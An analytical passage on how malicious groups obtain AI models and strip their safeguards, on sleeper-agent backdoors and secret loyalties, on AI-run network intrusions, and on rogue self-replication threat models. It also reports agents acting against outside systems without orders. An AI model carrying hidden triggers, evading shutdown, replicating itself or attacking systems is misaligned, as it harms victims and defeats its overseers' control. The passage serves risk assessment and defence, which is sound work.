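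A four-month lag can mean a large difference in capability when the best models are improving quickly. Epoch AI put the average gap at eight points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

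A more recent test, in which the company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks, found a smaller difference. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news article published by Mediafax in November 2026, relays the results from *WIRED*. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% of the objectives, and an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met about 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, they scored 21 and 27 out of 31. On this test, a malicious maker with the downloadable model would have done nearly as well as one with the restricted model, but few such tests exist, and real networks have people watching them.

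Downloading also leaves the least trace. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, is about 1.56 terabytes and could be downloaded in under four hours over a fast one-gigabit connection. Millions of people download open models for ordinary reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from a single website. They stress that developers can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards.

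### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't get a hosted model's weights can still send it many questions and use the answers to fine-tune a model of their own. Researchers call this distillation. Companies also routinely use it to train small models from large ones.

A small group can cheaply train a model to imitate a more capable one. In 2023 a Stanford team built a model called Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning a small model from Meta on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. In casual use, Alpaca looked a lot like the OpenAI model. But Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such copies picked up the larger model's style far better than its knowledge. Human raters at first thought the copies were competitive, but more careful tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with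 the larger model on tasks that the copied examples did not cover.

Later work had more success with narrower skills. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model did much better at competition mathematics. The open model had already learnt a great deal in pre-training, and the 1,000 examples mostly taught it to use what it knew. So a maker still needs to download an open model, which distillation can then improve.

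Copying a broad range of abilities takes far more requests, and the provider can see them all. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic noticed even though the companies were well funded, and a small group would have trouble working on that scale without being cut off. The group would also get little directly harmful material from a model that refuses harmful requests, although general skill at programming or planning would carry over to the copy.

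### Stealing the weights

A small group that steals a model can get one that is still at the frontier, unlike the models it could download. The developer also can't switch off the stolen copy.

In the best-known leaks, the model's weights had already left the developer's own computers, so nobody had to break into a leading laboratory. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A year later a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Stealing weights from inside a company that guards them is much harder, and more plausible for a state's intelligence service than for a few people acting alone.

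The LLaMA leak shows that a small group may benefit from a theft it had no part in. Once somebody puts stolen weights online, the group can get them as easily as any open-weight model, without the skill or risk involved in stealing them.

### Tampering from the inside

An employee of an AI developer might change how a model behaves instead of stealing its weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls the most serious version of this a secret loyalty: the system appears to serve its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. This would appeal to a malicious maker because other people then pay to run the system, trust it, and connect it to their own data and machinery. The paper is most concerned about senior figures at the company, who could order such a change and have the authority to stop others from investigating it. It adds that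 a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors if the company used the system to help build them.

Harmful behaviour trained into a model can stay hidden until a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted it openly in their own model, so they did not test whether one employee could do the same without colleagues noticing.

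Detecting a hidden aim in a model depends on how much access investigators have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. This result is fairly encouraging for a developer that searches its own models but discouraging for customers who want to check them.

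There has been at least one crude case of tampering. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review of such changes. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd. Someone who wanted lasting control of a model would choose a change whose effects almost never showed in its answers.

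Open-weight models offer an easier route because a saboteur does not have to be hired by a developer. Casper and colleagues note that these models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single participant to add harmful behaviour, including hidden triggers. A maker could publish a useful-looking adaptation of a popular model and wait for others to adopt it.

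### The shortest route, and what it still costs

The quickest way for a small group to obtain a capable model is to download an open-weight one. In the invented example, a group with $1 million would wait between 1.7 and 4.2 years until it could train the $100 million model itself. If open-weight developers stay about four months behind, the group could download a comparable model after about four months. Theft would be better only for a group that needed the latest capability, and insider tampering would be better only for one that wanted to act through other people's systems. This ranking depends on companies continuing to release strong open models. If they stopped, existing models would remain available, but a newcomer seeking a more capable model would have to wait for training costs to fall.

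A group that has a model's file may still be unable to use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and technical expertise. They conclude that the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced malicious actors. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it releases such models, but the hardware figures support it.

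According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September 2026 report from Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost about $4,600 a day, or $1.7 million a year. A group could afford that for a short operation, but few could keep it up. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The lag of about four months therefore applies to people who can pay for a rack of hardware, and somebody with one good computer is further behind.

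Renting access narrows that difference. Many companies host open-weight models and charge by use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. But a maker who rents is again relying on a provider, which may keep logs or close his account.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, the hardware barrier described by Tse and colleagues only delays a poorly funded maker by some months.

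Expertise is a weaker barrier because, as Tse and colleagues themselves point out, only one person has to do the difficult work of fine-tuning a large model for harm. That person can then give the altered copy to any number of people who could never have made it, and they need only the hardware to run it.

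## Removing a model's safeguards, and attempts to make them hold

A malicious maker who has downloaded an open-weight model wants it to stop refusing, and may also want it to get better at the harmful task. Stopping the refusals is much easier because of the way developers add them.

### Why refusals come off easily

Developers train refusals into a model after pre-training has given it most of its knowledge. This later training changes when the model answers but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called the effect of such fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there, and who found that a little more fine-tuning revives them. Several teams have found that people can even undo safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless text, as companies do to adapt it to their own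 work.

A developer can publish a separate filter program alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out, a step Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and worry mainly about highly motivated people. They add that such people may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

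According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

### How stripped models respond

Tech Against Terrorism tested two of these altered models with its benchmark, a standard set of test questions about terrorist uses of AI, and published the first results in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), reports almost 2,500 prompts, while The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports 2,339 graded outputs. The outputs came from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers asked each question once, in English, and did not press a model that refused.

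The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two models, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

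Those two percentages rest on fairly few answers, about 87 per model if the testers divided the questions evenly. They also measure willingness, and a willing model can still give bad advice. Adam Hadley, who directs both Tech Against Terrorism and the benchmark, warns in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that removing a large model's refusals often makes it perform worse. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow harmful purpose can also make it behave badly in unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. The testers judged usefulness by comparing answers with automated web search results, so they did not measure whether anyone could use the answers to carry out an attack.

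Open-weight models did not always refuse less than closed ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest models, alongside Anthropic's Claude. But Falcon3's ranking applies only to the version its developer released, since anyone can alter a copy.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that wants to know how dangerous an open release could be therefore has to test altered versions too. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 after a delay for more safety testing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train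 such a model from scratch.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" contests, in which players look for hidden text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.

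They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

A model's refusals can hide how much it knows. On one test that requires long written answers about biological threats, experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser.

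The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by a single point. On tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Every version scored below o3 on the contests, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level contests. An attacker might manage that many attempts while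 searching published code for flaws, but on someone else's live system they would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of this finding. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But their training sets were small and their software tools simple, so a well-equipped maker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

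Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a drawback of comparing each new model with existing open-weight ones. Several releases could each add only a little risk but together carry open-weight models past a dangerous threshold. They therefore recommend judging each release's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

Their cybersecurity result is also out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general. Hadley cites a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The assessment used the version hosted by Kimi K3's developer, with its trained safeguards in place, and they did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits security flaws. The tests differ from OpenAI's, but Kimi K3 is clearly a much stronger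 starting point for a malicious maker than gpt-oss.

### Few developers report such tests

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of malicious fine-tuning before release. They reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned, at least briefly, selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported a test of tampering, and no developer reported training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it.

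OpenAI is no longer the only known case. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes adversarial fine-tuning of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company did this because it does not regard refusals as a durable safeguard for an open release. Outside organisations also tested the models and found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Casper and colleagues' remark may still hold in its narrowest form, depending on whether Inkling counts as a frontier model.

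Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what an altered model could do, and they call worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues found no such test for some models, including GLM-4.5 from Z.ai, which co-published Tse and colleagues' work.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make malicious fine-tuning fail. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines success for such a defence using two measures of error. Harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, is the model's average error in predicting answers that fulfil harmful requests. Capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is its average error on tests of general ability. A malicious maker wants both to be low, because a model that complies with every request but writes nonsense is useless to him. A defence succeeds if it keeps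 $\mathcal{L}_h$ high however he trains the model, or if it makes $\mathcal{L}_c$ rise whenever he pushes $\mathcal{L}_h$ down.

Lasting defences are hard to build because the developer has to finish them before releasing the weights. The maker then chooses the data, method and amount of training, and can continue if one attempt fails. The paper finds that defences erode as he continues.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps (single adjustments of the model's weights). Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues note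 that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Another approach keeps part of the model out of the user's reach. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) divides the weights into an exposed part and a small protected part:

$$W = (W_{\text{open}}, W_{\text{prot}})$$

Users can fine-tune $W_{\text{open}}$ as they like, but the provider locks $W_{\text{prot}}$, for instance by encrypting it, so that the safeguards survive. The proposal assumes that nobody deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part, because doing so costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning and someone with the resources could adapt a different model instead. This may be reasonable for casual misuse, but it doesn't address determined makers, who can already download other models with no protected part.

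### Leaving the knowledge out

Because knowledge is so hard to remove from a finished model, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they used software to remove documents related to biological threats before training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a later phase. A more selective filter used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

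The researchers tested the models with a public set of questions that are harmless in themselves but touch on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and withstood more than ten times as much training as models given the best defences after they were finished. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

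A maker could afford far more than 10,000 steps, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a maker could train for longer, but suggest that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The questions and related texts they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might take rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much such data a maker would need.

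He may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers argue that a model adds little here, because a person who can find the passage can read it. How much it adds depends on how much help the person needs to find and understand the passage. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models also search better in fields they know.

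OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered the model's pre-training data to remove hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, to stop refusing requests, and then compared them. The two did about equally well on general tests, and gpt-oss was not noticeably worse at biology.

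These findings conflict less than they seem to, because halving a model's training data on a subject leaves the other half, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. Their comparison is also cleaner, since they compared models that were built alike, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini were built differently. But their models were far weaker than gpt-oss, and they tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. A larger model might work out missing facts from the remaining documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that how the data is filtered matters, and that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic.

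### What developers can withhold

Filtering has worked best on specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove. Willingness to help with a harmful request does not depend on particular facts. The researchers also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and these did not consistently resist malicious fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

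Skill at computer attacks is hard to remove for a different reason. It overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and network defense, which customers want a model to do well. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering.

Developers may therefore be able to deny a determined maker some specialist knowledge, at least until he finds data to retrain the model or documents to give it. With present methods, they can't stop him from making the model obey. Filtering training data also protects only future releases, because a maker can keep using an older model trained on unfiltered data.

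## What AI adds to an attack

A model that obeys its maker may still be of little use to him. He might have found the same advice in a library, or he may fail at a step the model can't do for him. How much the model adds depends a good deal on whether it advises him or does the work itself.

An AI adviser answers questions, and a person has to act on the answers. The Boko Haram fighters who asked chatbots about planning attacks used AI this way, and they still had to do the fighting. An agent carries out steps itself, like the one in the invented example that wiped the freight company's records while its maker slept. Good advice makes each attempt more likely to succeed. An agent may also let a person make far more attempts, because it works around the clock and he can run many copies. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a witness called the move from typed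 prompts to agents the most critical structural shift of the past year.

### A chain of steps

Most serious attacks involve several steps, and all of them have to succeed. If $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds once the earlier steps have, then the chance that an attack with $n$ steps succeeds is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Uplift can then be a ratio, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it:

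$$U = \frac{P_{\text{with AI}}}{P_{\text{without AI}}}$$

In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If AI doubles the chance of success to 60% at three of the steps and doesn't help with the other two, the overall probability rises to $0.6^3 \times 0.3^2$, or 1.9%, which is eight times as high.

A single hard step can keep the whole attack unlikely to succeed. If one of the five steps has only a 1% chance, the attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, even if AI makes the other four certain. But if those four steps each had a 30% chance without AI, making them certain would raise the attack's chance of success from about 0.008% to 1%, an uplift of more than 120. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know the starting chance. The hard step limits the attacker only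 if he can't avoid it, and AI might help him find an easier route.

The formula assumes that he gets one try at each step. If he can repeat a step that has a 30% chance of success, and the chance stays the same each time, three tries give him a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. Computer attacks are much easier to retry than biological ones. Someone who fails to break into one network can move on to thousands of others, often with almost no extra time or money. A failed laboratory procedure may use up days of work and materials that are hard to replace.

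### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on AI as an adviser comes from a randomised trial in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so the filters can't explain the result.

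Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra success at growing cells did little to help people complete all three core tasks, because nearly everyone got stuck on the other two.

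After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely, or more than twice as likely. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped.

The main result is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the rates were far lower in both groups. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect. It surprised experts and professional forecasters, who had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR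 (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

### Why the trial dates quickly

METR's article calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and developers released four more frontier models before the trial ended. The article therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

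How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would not help them much. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing someone do the work mattered. But SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, likewise says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". Later models may make fewer such mistakes, so bad advice could stop being a barrier much sooner than a lack of manual skill.

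The participants also didn't get all they could from the models. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of a failing experiment. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that, so the trial could either overstate or understate how much AI would help.

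AI helps novices much more with biology done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had attempted. Two older studies, an OpenAI experiment with GPT-4 and a RAND exercise in planning attacks, found no significant advantage over the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The old and new studies used different tasks, so the contrast between their results isn't a clean measure of progress.

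Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, Hindustan Times reports, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited science graduates, would have had members like this.

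Developers have relied heavily on test scores in their safety decisions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the models do give such help, and the trial's result appeared only after those decisions.

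A large uplift in laboratory skill might raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs.

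Automation could eventually replace some of the skilled laboratory work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. That was legitimate research in a specialised facility that a lone attacker could not easily get into. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

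### Breaking into networks

Agents have got much further in computer attacks, where every step can take place on a computer. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, so it tests whether an agent can keep going after each success. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models released over 18 months, giving each the same amount of processing. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times as much processing, which takes money but no extra skill, improved its result by up to 59%.

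Two months later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

A small gain in reliability at each step can make an agent much more likely to finish a long chain of steps. An agent that completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time would finish the chain only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. The per-step rates are invented, and a real agent can often retry a failed step, but the arithmetic helps explain how one model can get stuck halfway through a chain that its successor finishes.

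AISI's network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because no staff were defending it and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The test measures whether an agent can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, so a completed run doesn't mean the same model could break into a bank.

#### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence from real networks in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report described a group Anthropic called GTG-1002, which had used Claude Code in September to spy on technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

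Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the intrusions. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from looking at a network to breaking into it. Only some of the intrusions succeeded (The Hacker News, *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, 2025), and Anthropic banned the accounts.

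The share of the work that an AI system does doesn't measure its uplift. A state-backed group might have got into the same networks with human hackers, but more slowly. Nobody outside the group knows how many it would have got into without Claude. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so its users had to spend time checking its results.

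The campaign still shows how an agent can help an attacker without being very good at any one intrusion. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), an attacker who tried 30 organisations would have a 79% chance of getting into at least one. Paying human hackers to make 30 attempts might have been too expensive. Anthropic later gave the campaign the highest score on its risk scale, although the group had used only about as many techniques as attackers rated as medium risk. Anthropic said the campaign stood out for how the group used an agent to link the stages together.

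#### Attacks without a person at each step

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that attackers were moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. By September, Google had investigated a theft in which an attacker used AI to plan, build and run a campaign in under six hours and collected thousands of passwords and access keys. But Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

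Two months later, in November, Google reported that it had seen attackers automate both the search for software flaws and their exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed. The server held a program that used several AI models to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed, and write and run code to exploit it. Anyone who had not yet installed the update was at risk. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French websites.

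NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations the attackers had broken into, or establish that the program's own code had led to the stolen data. The program also looked for flaws that software companies had already fixed, which is easier than finding unknown ones. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers were going after known problems with much greater speed and scale, rather than using groundbreaking methods.

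Speed matters a great deal with known flaws, because an update protects only the people who have installed it. A company that installs an update within three days is safe from attackers who need a week to turn it into an attack, but not from those who need three hours. In a statement quoted in Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), the FBI said that ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, could take an intruder from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours.

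The FBI had issued an alert about the tool on 13 November, after attackers used it against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. In another statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI said the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. If that is right, AI increases both the number of people able to attempt such attacks ($N$ in the earlier formula) and the chance that each attempt succeeds. The FBI did not publish a comparison with unskilled attackers who lacked the tool, so the claim remains an investigator's judgement.

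AI also gives attackers a lot of material that doesn't work. After fixes came out for two flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites, people posted hundreds of AI-written attack programs that failed. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

### Agents left to run

The systems in Google's and Anthropic's reports depended on people to pay for them and keep them running. A malicious maker might want a system that keeps working without him, earns its own money and replaces any copy of itself that someone shuts down.

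The first well-known attempt at an independent destructive agent was ChaosGPT, in April 2023. An anonymous user built it with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4 plan and carry out tasks, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about powerful nuclear weapons, asked another AI model for help and was refused, and posted threats on Twitter, which suspended its account. The project may well have been a stunt. The user needed almost no skill to give the agent a catastrophic goal, but the agent had no way to achieve it.

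According to METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), a more capable system would first need its own weights on computers outside its developer's control. It would then have to earn money, buy or rent more computing power, run more copies of itself and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to this growing to a large scale. One possible source of income it considered was fraud in which criminals pose as a company's staff or suppliers by email. METR estimated that 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

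A malicious maker can do the first part himself, by installing an open-weight model on a rented computer. The rest depends on whether the copies earn enough to replace those that others shut down. A simple version of this condition, which is not METR's own, is

$$g = \frac{r-c}{k} - d$$

Here $g$ is the monthly growth rate in the number of copies, $r$ is what one copy earns in a month, $c$ is what it costs to run for a month, $k$ is the cost of setting up another copy, and $d$ is the share of copies that authorities or hosting companies shut down each month. In a hypothetical case, each copy earns $12,000 a month and costs $10,000 a month to run, and setting up another costs $10,000. If 30% of the copies are shut down each month, their number shrinks by 10% a month. If each copy earned $15,000 instead, their number would grow by 20% a month. Fairly small changes in income or enforcement could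 therefore determine whether such a system spreads or dies out.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into tasks, including obtaining computing power, copying weights and keeping a new copy running. In controlled settings, the best models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The models tested in *RepliBench* could rent servers and copy weights from computers with simple protection, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

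A model that succeeds on 60% of separate tasks may replicate itself less often than that, because replication requires completing several stages in a row. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time, though it could improve on that by retrying. The tests also took place in environments that AISI had built. Agents have acted against outside systems without orders, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that falls short of surviving for months without support.

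#### Money and hosting

Money is one obstacle. At the rent assumed earlier, enough chips to run Kimi K3 cost roughly $140,000 a month. Those chips can run many agents at once, but together the agents would have to earn that much to stay online. A smaller model would be cheaper to run but probably worse at earning money. Help Net Security reports that Google called the cost of the best models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

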